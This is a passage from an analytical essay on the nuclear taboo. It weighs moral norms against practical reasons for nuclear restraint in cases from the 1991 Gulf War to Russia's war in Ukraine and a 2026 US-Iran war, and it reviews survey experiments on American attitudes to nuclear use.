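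But Cheney also gave a practical reason. The Cold War was ending, and the army had less need for weapons designed to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. He doubted the value of a nuclear artillery shell that exploded only 10 or 12 miles from the gun. Officers may have stopped thinking about battlefield nuclear weapons because they no longer had a use for them.

The American public was less reluctant. Terrill reports that many people told pollsters they would accept nuclear use if it saved significant numbers of American lives, and one political group bought full-page newspaper advertisements in favour of it. According to a wartime chronology in the Pentagon's online archive, GulfLINK (1996), constituents were suggesting nuclear use to members of Congress in mid-February. If nuclear use had become contrary to the American self-image, officials seem to have felt this more strongly than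 many voters did.

Coalition aircraft flew more than 100,000 sorties in 43 days and wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems. The attacks killed relatively few civilians immediately, but Tannenwald attributes a vast number of later deaths to disease and to shortages of food, clean water and medical care. She sees the acceptance of such harm as a permissive effect of the taboo. Officials said conventional weapons could do equivalent damage without the moral "downside".

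That statement supports her interpretation, since it treats the type of weapon as a moral issue separate from the damage it causes. But the taboo cannot be the whole reason people accepted the bombing. Most Americans accepted the burning of Japanese cities in 1945, before any norm against nuclear weapons existed. Many of the deaths in Iraq came some time after the bombing, which probably also reduced criticism. Isolating the permissive effect would require knowing how people would have judged the same campaign if they had regarded nuclear weapons as ordinary.

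### Whether conventional weapons were enough

The strongest rival explanation is that the United States did not need nuclear weapons. Its aircraft and cruise missiles could find and destroy targets that earlier planners might have assigned to an atomic bomb. The ground offensive lasted about 100 hours. U.S. Central Command estimated afterwards that Iraq had lost roughly 3,800 tanks, while American forces lost 15 in combat. Nuclear weapons could have added little to this military success, and using them would have caused fallout, angered allies and set a dangerous precedent.

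Tannenwald accepts that the coalition had adequate alternatives to nuclear weapons. But she argues that explaining their non-use this way assumes they are a last resort, and doesn't explain why they aren't treated as just another weapon. Armies do not normally ask whether they can manage without artillery before using it. She also argues that the stigma against nuclear weapons helped produce the alternatives, because it encouraged governments to look for other ways to destroy the same targets.

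Tannenwald's reply explains why officials assumed from the start that they would use conventional forces, but a leader with no moral objection to nuclear weapons could have assumed the same. The coalition was trying to free Kuwait, and its own soldiers had to cross the battlefield. Using nuclear weapons would also have set an especially awkward precedent, because the coalition had justified the war partly by the need to destroy Iraq's nuclear programme. Tannenwald herself names the uncertain long-term consequences as the main material constraint.

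The decision about chemical retaliation comes closer to a real test. It dates from December 1990, before anyone knew how easily the coalition would win, and it covered the case where pressure for a nuclear strike would have been greatest. But Bush had other ways to punish Iraq, including an advance on Baghdad. American troops also had protective suits and had trained in them, so a gas attack might not have stopped the offensive. The war provides good evidence that a norm shaped what officials were willing to discuss, but little evidence that the United States would have used nuclear weapons if the norm had not existed.

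### Britain, the Soviet Union and Israel

Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in April 1982, and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. The Ministry of Defence acknowledged in 2003 that some of the ships had carried nuclear depth charges, which are anti-submarine weapons, but said there had been no intention to use them. Argentina could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but Britain won with conventional forces, and a nuclear attack on the islands would have killed the people Britain was trying to free. A decision not to use a nuclear depth charge at sea would be more revealing, because the explosion might have killed no civilians, but the navy also had conventional anti-submarine weapons.

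Soviet troops fought in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989 and left without defeating the resistance. Tannenwald cites the war as another case that deterrence does not explain, but she offers no record of Soviet leaders discussing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union publicly promised in 1982 not to use them first, but this required little change in Afghanistan, where it had not threatened to use them. Its troops were fighting scattered guerrillas, as American troops had in Vietnam, and defending an allied government in a country on the Soviet border. These are strong practical reasons for restraint. Evidence that Soviet leaders had moral objections would be especially valuable, because they had much less to fear from voters and protesters than American presidents did.

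Israel had more reason to consider nuclear weapons in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria made a surprise attack on territory Israel had occupied since 1967. Most major studies, according to Terrill, conclude that Israel had or probably had a nuclear option by then. Israel lost 400 tanks in Sinai in the first 48 hours. On 7 October the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, told Prime Minister Golda Meir and her colleagues that they were fighting for Israel's survival, not for Sinai. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of the ministers, told the historian Avner Cohen decades later that Dayan had proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration and that Meir had refused. Terrill finds it plausible that some leaders seriously considered a nuclear solution. He attributes Israel's non-use of nuclear weapons to open discussion among the leaders and to its battlefield victory on 14 October, which removed the need.

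Other Israeli leaders thought Dayan was too pessimistic and expected Israel's reserves to turn the war around. They may therefore have held back because of a norm against using nuclear weapons, or because they did not think Israel was desperate yet. They may also have feared retaliation, since Egypt had claimed to have biological weapons and had Soviet missiles that could reach Israel.

These three wars do not establish that the restraint came from a shared norm. Tannenwald acknowledges that the United States may be an easier case for her theory because it is a democracy in which public opinion matters. A fuller test, she notes, would require evidence from other governments, especially undemocratic ones. She also suggests that some states may respect the taboo only because others believe in it, and names Israel and Pakistan as possible examples.

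### Why non-nuclear states attacked

Tannenwald suggests that a widespread belief in the taboo may have made non-nuclear states more confident when they attacked nuclear ones, as China did in Korea. Showing this would require evidence that the attackers expected moral restraint, rather than thinking the stakes were too small for a nuclear response.

Argentina's military rulers may not have thought about nuclear weapons at all. Historians generally say they expected Britain to protest and negotiate rather than send a fleet. If they did not expect even a conventional war, they had little reason to consider whether Britain would use nuclear weapons.

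Tannenwald lists Iraq among the non-nuclear states that have attacked nuclear ones, but its case is more complicated than the list suggests. Iraq invaded Kuwait, which had no nuclear weapons, and the American-led coalition then began the war of 1991. Iraq's missile attacks on Israel, which did have nuclear weapons, are a clearer example.

Captured Iraqi records suggest that Saddam did not rely on moral restraint to keep the United States from using nuclear weapons. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), a summary of a talk, quotes David Palkki, who helped run an archive of those records, as saying that Saddam thought a nuclear strike possible even if Iraq used no chemical or biological weapons. Saddam told the president of Yemen that Iraq was ready to withstand one. This could have been a boast, but his government also rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad, dispersed the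 Republican Guard and studied the effects of nuclear strikes. He placed his hopes in American unwillingness to accept casualties, and told his staff that Iraq would win if it lost four soldiers for every American killed.

Saddam did not trust Israel either. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) describes his growing fear from December 1989 that Israel was preparing a surprise attack, and his suspicion of Bush's intentions. During the war Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads, and its commanders could not use chemical or biological warheads without his authorization. Saddam wanted Israel to retaliate so that Arab governments would leave the coalition, but Terrill argues that he wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation. He seems to have expected Israel to respond differently to conventional missiles than to gas. That expectation resembles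 reliance on one of Schelling's conventions more than a belief in Israeli moral restraint.

Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria planned for the possibility that Israel would use nuclear weapons. They aimed to recover occupied land rather than destroy Israel. Syria had no plan to advance beyond the Golan Heights, and according to one source it asked Egypt not to bomb Israel within its pre-1967 borders. Egypt obtained Soviet Scud missiles, and its president, Anwar Sadat, had announced that it would use biological weapons if Israel used them first. These precautions suggest that the two governments did not rely on a taboo to protect them. They limited their aims partly because they suspected that Israel had nuclear weapons, but also because their supply systems were weak and their troops needed to stay under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles.

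The small stakes therefore explain these attacks better than confidence in a norm does. However, a norm still plays a part if governments expected one another to save nuclear weapons for national survival because any lesser use would be disgraceful. They could also have expected this because nuclear use was dangerous for everyone. Either way, the attacker's safety depended on the other side seeing how limited the attack was. Egypt's leaders thought the limits of their attack should have been obvious, but Dayan believed Israel itself was in danger.

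## Russia in Ukraine and the United States in Iran, 2022–2026

In January 2022 five nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, traces these words to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s. Seven weeks after the declaration, Russia invaded Ukraine, and its leaders began to hint at nuclear use. In 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the American president threatened to destroy a civilization.

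Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in either war. Ukraine has none, but several of the countries that arm it do, so Russia had reason to fear their retaliation. Iran had no nuclear weapons and no ally that had promised to defend it. Historians can read what officials told one another in secret during the Korean and Vietnam wars, but for these two wars they must rely on public statements, leaks and recollections, which are weaker evidence of motive.

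### Russian threats and the alarm of autumn 2022

When President Vladimir Putin announced the invasion on 24 February 2022, he warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen in its history. Three days later he ordered Russia's deterrent forces into a "special mode of combat duty", but American officials saw no significant change in their activity. Putin's warnings seemed meant to keep NATO out of the war, and he did not threaten to use a nuclear weapon against Ukraine.

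The danger grew in September, when a Ukrainian offensive recaptured most of the Kharkiv region. On 21 September Putin called up reservists and promised to protect Russian territory by all available means, adding that this was "not a bluff". On 30 September he declared four partly occupied Ukrainian regions to be Russian, which seemed to extend his promise to land where Ukrainian troops were advancing. In the same speech he said the United States had created a "precedent" by bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki. His appeal to a 77-year-old precedent suggests that he did not regard nuclear weapons as ordinary.

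On 6 October 2022 President Joe Biden told Democratic donors that the world had not faced such a prospect of "Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis. According to Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024), American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 50 per cent if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops in Kherson, in the south. On 23 October the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, claimed in calls to several Western counterparts that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Western governments rejected the claim and worried that it was a pretext for escalation. In November the *New York Times* reported that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how they might use a battlefield nuclear weapon, though Putin had not taken part.

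Washington sent its warnings mostly in private. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said on 25 September that the government had warned Moscow of "catastrophic consequences" if it used nuclear weapons, but he didn't publicly describe them. Woodward reports that the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, told Shoigu in October that the United States would reconsider every limit it had placed on its role in the war. On 14 November the CIA director, William Burns, repeated the warning to Russia's foreign intelligence chief in Ankara. American officials probably had a conventional response in mind. President Emmanuel Macron of France said openly that France would not answer a nuclear attack on Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

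Governments friendlier to Russia also spoke against using nuclear weapons. On 26 October India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told Shoigu that neither side should resort to the nuclear option. On 4 November President Xi Jinping of China, meeting the German chancellor in Beijing, called on other countries to oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons, but did not name Russia. Ten days later the White House reported that Xi and Biden had both opposed nuclear use or threats in Ukraine, but the Chinese account of their meeting left this out. On 16 November the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes Russia, declared in Bali that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". The declaration recorded disagreement among the members about the war, but not about this statement on nuclear weapons.

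By then the military crisis had passed. Russia withdrew its troops from the city of Kherson and the rest of the west bank of the Dnipro by 11 November, before Ukraine could trap them. The event that most worried American intelligence therefore never happened, and nobody knows what Putin would have done if it had, just as nobody knows what Eisenhower would have done without the 1953 armistice in Korea.

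### Fear of NATO and the disapproval of friends

Deterrence can explain Russia's restraint well. Even a conventional NATO attack on Russian forces in Ukraine could have caused Russia to lose the war, and it might have led to a nuclear war between Russia and the United States.

Russia also had little to gain on the battlefield. Ukrainian troops were spread along a front of roughly a thousand kilometres, so one small nuclear weapon would have destroyed few of them, a difficulty that Dyson and colleagues had identified in Vietnam. Using many would have endangered Russian soldiers and contaminated land that Putin had just claimed for Russia. He could instead have exploded one over the Black Sea or a city to frighten Ukraine into surrender, but this might have strengthened Ukrainian resistance and brought NATO in. Putin's statement on 27 October that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political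 or military sense fits these military facts, whatever his motives were.

The statements by China and India are the best evidence for the norm. Neither country had condemned the invasion at the United Nations, and both were buying large amounts of Russian oil. They tolerated a conventional war that had already killed tens of thousands of people but objected to nuclear use. They therefore treated the type of weapon as important in itself, as the State Department official had expected Asian opinion to do in 1950.

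But both governments also had selfish reasons to object to the precedent. China might have worried that nuclear use would lead Japan or South Korea to build nuclear weapons, and India might have worried that Pakistan would learn from the example. Neither country announced a penalty, so Putin could expect disapproval but could only guess whether he would lose oil sales or Chinese electronics.

Burns said in December 2022 that he thought Xi's and Modi's concerns were affecting the Russians. He had delivered the American warning himself, so he had little reason to exaggerate what others had done. But he was judging Russian thinking from outside, and his government had an interest in encouraging China and India to keep objecting.

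These influences are hard to separate because they came so close together. Within about eight weeks, Washington threatened retaliation, Russia's partners objected, and the Russian army at Kherson escaped. Each of these made nuclear use less attractive, and there is no record of a decision Russia made when only one of them applied.

The American threat of retaliation may also have depended on the norm. The United States had stayed out of the war when Russian forces destroyed much of Mariupol and killed thousands of civilians, yet it threatened drastic action over a nuclear weapon that might have killed fewer people. American officials may have thought nuclear use was uniquely wrong, or they may have been protecting a convention of the kind Schelling described, because letting Russia use a nuclear weapon unpunished would have encouraged other states to do the same. In either case, the threat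 was easier to believe because everyone already saw nuclear use as a different kind of act.

### Russia's wider conditions for nuclear use

Russia kept making threats after 2022. In March 2023 Putin announced he would station battlefield nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in May 2024 he ordered an exercise with such weapons. The Russian foreign-policy scholar Sergei Karaganov argued in June 2023 for nuclear strikes on European countries if they did not back down. Several Russian experts published objections, and in October 2023 Putin said he saw no need to lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons.

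Putin lowered Russia's stated threshold for using nuclear weapons on 19 November 2024, when he approved a new nuclear doctrine. The 2020 version had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that endangered "the very existence of the state". The new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear one as a joint attack by both, which clearly refers to Ukraine and its suppliers. On the same day, Ukraine fired American long-range missiles into Russia with Washington's permission. Two days later, Russia responded by hitting the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new nuclear-capable missile carrying conventional warheads.

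Russia's conduct has been more cautious than its doctrine. Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers from Russia's nuclear forces. The success of the drone attack worried the head of America's nuclear command about similar weaknesses in the United States (Liang 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). Russian doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response among the conditions for nuclear use. Russia still did not use nuclear weapons, perhaps because it had plenty of other bombers and missiles left, or because the reasons that held in 2022 still applied.

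T. V. Paul regarded wider conditions for nuclear use as a sign that the tradition of non-use was weakening. Russia's 2024 doctrine is evidence of such weakening in what Russia is prepared to say, but it does not establish that Russia has become more willing to use nuclear weapons. Russia had an obvious reason to sound less restrained than it was, since it wanted Western governments to stop supplying missiles to Ukraine.

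### Iran as a cleaner test

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran replied with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's energy exports pass. Two nuclear-armed states were fighting one that had no nuclear weapons. Researchers had asked Americans about a different version of this situation in a 2017 survey.

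Iran could still do great harm. Its Revolutionary Guards threatened to deprive the United States and its partners of the region's oil and gas for years, and a nuclear strike would have given them a strong reason to try. But Iran was already using much of its conventional force, so it could threaten less additional retaliation than NATO could against Russia. American law also placed few obstacles to a strike. Dumbacher notes in *Better-Than-Nothing Deals* that the president alone can decide to launch a nuclear attack.

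The war is also a better test of the norm than the 1991 Gulf War because conventional weapons did not achieve everything the attackers wanted. Iran still had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly twelve nuclear weapons if enriched further. The United States had dropped the world's largest conventional bomb on Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. Dumbacher argues that even a full air war could not eliminate the nuclear programme without ground troops. Removing the uranium would probably take thousands of soldiers several weeks, according to *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall* (Davenport, 2026).

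Someone who saw nuclear weapons as ordinary might therefore have found a use for them. Annahar's *The return of nuclear threats in the Middle East* (2026), an opinion article in a Lebanese newspaper, notes that people had been suggesting limited nuclear strikes on the uranium since June 2025. It is unclear whether such strikes would have worked. Davenport doubts that the United States could locate all the material, and fallout might have reached American partners in the Gulf. Iran is a better test than Ukraine because it could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but the United States may still have held back because nuclear strikes would not have been useful.

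### Talk of an Israeli bomb

The first public alarm concerned Israel. In March David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency, said on a podcast that Israel "could get seriously destroyed" if the war continued and might then consider using a nuclear weapon. He wanted the United States to declare victory and leave. When a reporter asked Trump about this on 16 March, he said that "Israel would never do that", according to *Trump says Israel won’t use a nuclear weapon in Iran* (2026).

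Both remarks were unusual because the United States does not officially admit that Israel has nuclear weapons. *Nuclear brink* (2026), from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World, suggests that Sacks may have been the first senior American official to acknowledge them openly. About thirty Democratic members of Congress later asked the administration to disclose what it knew about the Israeli arsenal and raised the possibility that Israel might use it against Iran.

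None of this shows that Israel considered a nuclear strike. Sacks was not a defence official, Trump said Sacks had not shared the assessment with him, and Sacks gave the warning while arguing for an end to the war. The warning is better evidence of what people expected. Sacks assumed that Israel might use the bomb if its survival were in doubt, as some accounts say Dayan considered doing in 1973. He presented nuclear use as a disaster that America should prevent, not as an option that Israel was entitled to take.

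### "A whole civilization will die tonight"

In early April Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz or face attacks on its power plants and bridges. On 7 April, hours before his deadline, he wrote on his social media site that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again". He said he did not want this to happen but that it probably would.

People immediately disagreed about whether Trump meant nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *A Madman Without a Strategy* (2026), issued the same day, argued that no other American weapon could destroy a civilization in a day. But Trump had been threatening bridges and power plants all week, so he may have been exaggerating what conventional bombing would do. Vice President JD Vance added to the uncertainty by saying that American forces had tools they "so far haven't decided to use". The people running an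 account associated with his predecessor, Kamala Harris, took this as a hint of nuclear use. The White House called them "absolute buffoons" and replied that Vance had implied "literally nothing" of the kind.

The government's denial was less firm than this sounds. When the news agency AFP asked whether Trump was prepared to use a nuclear weapon, the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, answered that "only the President knows where things stand and what he will do", according to Al Jazeera's *US denies nuclear plan as deadline on threat to Iran ‘civilisation’ looms* (2026). She may have wanted to keep Iran guessing, as Baker had done with Iraq in 1991, or she may not have known what Trump would do.

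Pope Leo XIV and many governments and public figures abroad criticized the threat. Representative Joaquin Castro asked Trump to state immediately that he was not considering nuclear weapons. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, wanted the cabinet to consider removing him under the Twenty-fifth Amendment. If it did not, she wanted Congress to end the war. The Arms Control Association warned that nuclear use would destroy American alliances and expose everyone in the chain of command to prosecution for war crimes.

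That evening Trump announced a two-week ceasefire and said that Iran and the United States had settled almost all their differences. It is unclear whether the threat coerced Iran into the ceasefire, because Iran had proposed a ten-point peace plan the day before, which Trump had called significant but not good enough, and Pakistani mediators were already at work. Talks in Islamabad then failed on 12 April, and Iran continued to restrict shipping through the strait. Squassoni (2026), in *Nuclear costs of the Iran War*, considers the threat empty and suspects that Trump wanted a dramatic background for a ceasefire that was already coming.

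### Trump's two reasons

On 23 April a reporter asked Trump whether he would use a nuclear weapon against Iran. Trump asked why he would need one, since the United States had "in a very conventional way" already decimated Iran. He then said that a nuclear weapon "should never be allowed to be used by anybody".

The first answer is about usefulness, so it would no longer apply if conventional weapons failed. It was also optimistic about the war, since the uranium was still in Iran, the strait was not fully open and the talks had stalled. If usefulness was all that mattered to Trump, these disappointments should have made the nuclear option more attractive. The second answer rules out nuclear use by any country for any reason, which goes further than American policy. Trump had said similar things before, but mostly to argue against letting Iran have the bomb. *74 Times President Trump Has Made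 Clear* (2026), a White House list of his statements on Iran, quotes him in November 2024 calling nuclear weapons the greatest single threat to the world.

Trump soon changed his tone. On 7 May, after Iran attacked three American destroyers, he told reporters that if the ceasefire collapsed they would see "one big glow" coming from Iran. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says world will see ‘one big glow’ from Iran* (2026) interpreted this as something far worse than conventional bombing. He may have meant burning oil fields, or nothing specific.

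Dumbacher finds no public evidence that Trump ever considered using nuclear weapons, and sees the war as a sign that countries still prefer to fight with conventional weapons, even over nuclear matters. That description is fair, but it is less conclusive as evidence for a moral norm. Squassoni, who is equally opposed to nuclear use, argues that it would have served "no earthly strategic or tactical purpose", and if she is right, a president with no moral objections would also have held back.

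The White House's behaviour on 7 April is more telling. Its staff quickly denied that Vance had hinted at using a nuclear weapon but did not withdraw the threat to end a civilization. They evidently thought the word "nuclear" would hurt them more than the prospect of mass death by other means. This fits what Tannenwald calls the taboo's permissive effect.

### The Pentagon's review

During the war, the Pentagon was reconsidering its nuclear options. On 17 March Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence, told Congress that the Pentagon was conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead of the full review that new administrations usually publish. Liang reports that the strategy review would examine the size of the nuclear force and possible new weapons for regional wars.

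Kadlec set out the reasoning in a written statement to a House subcommittee, *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec* (Kadlec 2026), on 22 April, the day before Trump said that nobody should be allowed to use a nuclear weapon. He argued that Russia and China had large stocks of low-yield weapons and might think they could use a few without ruinous consequences. To persuade potential adversaries that any nuclear use, "however limited, is unacceptable", he wanted the president to have "credible, limited options". These would include a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy, which he expected to enter limited service in the early 2030s.

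This is not a contradiction if the new weapons are only for retaliation, because the nuclear taboo concerns first use. Kadlec described them as a way to counter limited nuclear use by others. In September Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy and a leader of the review, told the Senate that the purpose was "deterring or responding effectively to a nuclear contingency", according to testimony published in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026).

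Other evidence is more consistent with a willingness to use nuclear weapons first. Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said in August that America would not change its official policy on when it might use nuclear weapons. That policy allows first use in extreme circumstances, which under Trump's 2018 review could include a major non-nuclear attack. Before he joined the government, Colby had written in favour of limited nuclear use in a war with China over Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) concluded that the two men had given little indication of whether the extra weapons were for starting a nuclear exchange or responding to one.

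Colby's main argument is that nuclear threats are not credible if a president's only options would cause a catastrophe out of proportion to the war's stakes, because the president would probably refuse to use them and an enemy would know it. He therefore wants options that a president might "rationally" choose. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), which relied on a recording of his speech, quotes Correll as saying that such options would raise the threshold for an adversary's nuclear use. Critics expect such options to lower the threshold for nuclear use, because they could also tempt a president who was losing a conventional war. Goddard and Larkin describe this trade-off.

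On 24 November Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley urged the Pentagon to drop the plans, calling battlefield nuclear weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction" (Wilkins, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). Opponents defeated the neutron bomb in the 1970s with the same objection.

Unlike Eisenhower and Dulles, Colby and Correll have not asked people to stop treating nuclear weapons as special. Colby said "God forbid" when he mentioned nuclear use in a local war, and both men present the new weapons as a way to prevent it. But Correll described cyber and other non-kinetic tools, conventional forces and "limited nuclear exchange" as parts of one range of options, which is closer to 1950s thinking. Colby said the public would not see the review, so outsiders may not learn how far it goes.

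### Do threats wear the norm down?

Annahar's article argues that the Iran war has made nuclear weapons a normal part of military discussion in the Middle East. This is a serious worry on Tannenwald's account, in which a taboo works partly by keeping people from thinking about the forbidden act. An official who hears about nuclear options every few months may start to compare them with the alternatives. Fear of escalation made Washington slower to send Ukraine some weapons, so other leaders may conclude from Russia's example that nuclear threats work, and make their own.

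However, earlier presidents also made nuclear threats, and the prohibition on use survived. The G20 called the threat of use inadmissible as well, which is a stricter standard than governments had generally observed during the Cold War. Leaders can therefore make more threats while a norm against threatening grows stronger, because people now condemn remarks they once let pass.

The outcry of 7 April is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because much of it concerned the killing of civilians, whatever the weapon. Pelosi's statement did not mention nuclear weapons, and the Arms Control Association said that a conventional attack on that scale would also be a massive war crime. The norm of noncombatant immunity could explain these reactions without a nuclear taboo. Several of the loudest American critics were also Trump's political opponents, who had other reasons to criticize him.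 China's and India's objections in 2022 are stronger evidence because they came from governments that wanted to stay on good terms with Russia.

A better test would compare reactions to similar threats over time, especially from governments that stand to lose by objecting. If Russia's partners or America's allies gradually stopped objecting, or accepted the excuse that everyone makes such threats, this would be evidence that the norm is eroding. Sanctions or lost arms sales would be stronger evidence than speeches that the norm still works. Public surveys from before and after 2022 also help, though voters do not decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

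The behaviour of non-nuclear states is another possible indicator, since they should want their own bombs if they no longer trust others not to use theirs. Dumbacher notes growing public support for nuclear weapons in Poland and South Korea. But Perkovich (2026) argues in *How the Iran War undermines the nuclear nonproliferation regime* that America's friends worry mainly that the United States will not defend them. The growing support could therefore reflect doubts about American protection rather than about the taboo.

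Records of the private discussions in Moscow in October 2022 and in Washington in April 2026 would be the most useful evidence. If officials had to justify even raising the nuclear option, the burden of proof still fell on those who favored nuclear use, as Tannenwald says it came to after 1945. If they asked for targets and yields first and turned to opinion only afterwards, the threats reflected a weaker norm. Historians may wait decades for these records, as they did for some from 1953.

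## Survey experiments that found a weak taboo

According to Tannenwald, the nuclear taboo can restrain a government through its leaders' consciences, opinion at home and opinion abroad. The last two depend on what ordinary people believe, or on what leaders think they believe. A president who orders first use will face a social penalty if voters find it close to unthinkable. If most voters would approve, the penalty at home may disappear, and they may even punish a president for holding back.

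Some evidence suggests that politicians take such penalties seriously. *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024) cites an experiment in which Israeli members of parliament were more willing to use military force when citizens supported it. But no public has had to judge a real nuclear attack since 1945, so researchers have to ask voters about hypothetical ones.

### Approval of the 1945 bombings

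Before these experiments, much of the evidence for a public taboo came from polls about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans polled approved of the bombings. In 2015, only 46 per cent called them "the right thing to do", according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

Answers to a more detailed question changed even more. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble 2017) reports that in November 1945, 53.5 per cent of Americans supported dropping both bombs as Truman had done, and another 22.7 per cent wished he had quickly dropped many more before Japan could surrender. By 2015 these figures had fallen to 28.5 and 2.9 per cent. The share who would have preferred to demonstrate the bomb over an unpopulated area rose from 13.8 to 31.6 per cent, and the share opposed to any use rose from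 4.5 to 14.4 per cent.

Many scholars and politicians took this decline as proof that Americans had acquired a nuclear taboo or had come to believe firmly in noncombatant immunity. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino doubted this because none of the polls made people choose between killing Japanese civilians and sending American soldiers to invade Japan. By 2015, Japan had long been an ally and respondents knew no one who might have to invade it, so they could condemn the bombings without giving anything up.

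### A laboratory in Syria

Sagan and Valentino had already tested public attitudes with Daryl Press in *Atomic Aversion*, using an online sample that the polling firm YouGov recruited to fill quotas. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) describe the procedure in *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During The COVID-19 Pandemic*. Respondents read an invented news article about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which American officials wanted to destroy with either conventional or nuclear weapons. Either attack would kill about 1,000 Syrian civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, but the conventional strike's chance was 90, 70 or 45 per cent, depending on which version the respondent received.

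A person who holds a taboo in the strict sense should reject the nuclear strike in all three versions, because better odds do not make a forbidden act acceptable. Someone who weighs consequences has no military reason to choose it when the odds are equal, but has a growing reason as the conventional strike becomes less likely to work. Both strikes kill the same number of civilians, so noncombatant immunity gives no reason to prefer one to the other, and the laboratory could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The design therefore removes several influences that historians of Korea and Vietnam cannot separate.

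Many more people preferred the nuclear strike when the conventional strike was less likely to work. Compared with the version in which both strikes were equally likely to work, the share preferring the nuclear strike was about 30 percentage points higher when the conventional strike had a 70 per cent chance, and 48 points higher when it had a 45 per cent chance. These figures come from a table by Peyton and colleagues. Their text gives 37 and 51 points, but in the table, those numbers are for a later replication. Approval of the nuclear strike, a separate question, rose by only 5 points in the 70 per cent version, too little to rule out chance, and by 28 points in the 45 per cent version.

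A rise of 48 points means that at least about half of the respondents would change their answer because of the odds alone. At most about 52 per cent, then, could have held a taboo that ruled out the nuclear strike whatever the odds. The true share was probably lower, since some people may have preferred the nuclear strike in every version.

In a second experiment, respondents read that the United States had already destroyed the laboratory with either 100 conventional cruise missiles or two nuclear ones. Both attacks again killed the same number of civilians. Approval was about 7 points lower for the nuclear attack, and the share who called it ethical was about 6 points lower. Both differences could have been due to chance.

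*Atomic Aversion* concludes that Americans have only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, one that has little in common with a taboo. Those who opposed nuclear use seem to have worried most about setting a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. In the earlier formula, this concern falls under F, the precedent cost, rather than M, the weight of their own moral refusal. This fits Paul's tradition of non-use better than Tannenwald's taboo.

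However, the reasons people give are not always their real ones. The scientists who studied nuclear use in Vietnam wrote a purely military report, although at least one had moral objections. A survey respondent who feels nuclear use is simply wrong may likewise give a reason that sounds more practical.

Later researchers repeated the experiment with mixed results. Press, Sagan and Valentino had excluded respondents who failed questions about the article, which can bias the comparison between groups. Peter Aronow and colleagues kept these respondents in a 2019 replication. They found a similar effect of the odds but a clearer aversion to nuclear use, with approval of the completed nuclear attack 12 points below approval of the conventional one. Peyton and colleagues ran the experiment three more times during the pandemic. The worse odds raised preference for the nuclear strike by only 8 and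 13 points and had no clear effect on approval. Unlike the earlier researchers, they could not offer a prize for careful reading, so some respondents may not have noticed the odds. Together, these studies provide good evidence that military usefulness matters to the public, but the figure of 48 points is probably not a reliable measure of how much.

### Hiroshima moved to Iran

The attack on the laboratory was a small strike on a military target. Sagan and Valentino (2017) next recreated the choice of 1945 in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a news story about an imaginary war. In the story, the United States imposed sanctions on Iran, Iran attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and Congress declared war. More than 10,000 American service members had died. The president could send the army on to Tehran, which would kill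 an estimated 20,000 more, or attack a large Iranian city to try to make Iran surrender.

Different groups read about different attacks on the city. Fifty-six per cent preferred a nuclear attack that killed 100,000 civilians to the invasion, and 67 per cent preferred a conventional attack that killed the same number. Sagan and Valentino restate these figures in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later published debate about how to interpret such results.

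| Attack on the city | Preferred it to the invasion | Would approve if the president ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 100,000 civilians killed | 67% | A larger majority than for the nuclear attacks |
| Nuclear, 100,000 civilians killed | 56% | About 60% |
| Nuclear, 2 million civilians killed | Less than half | About 60% |

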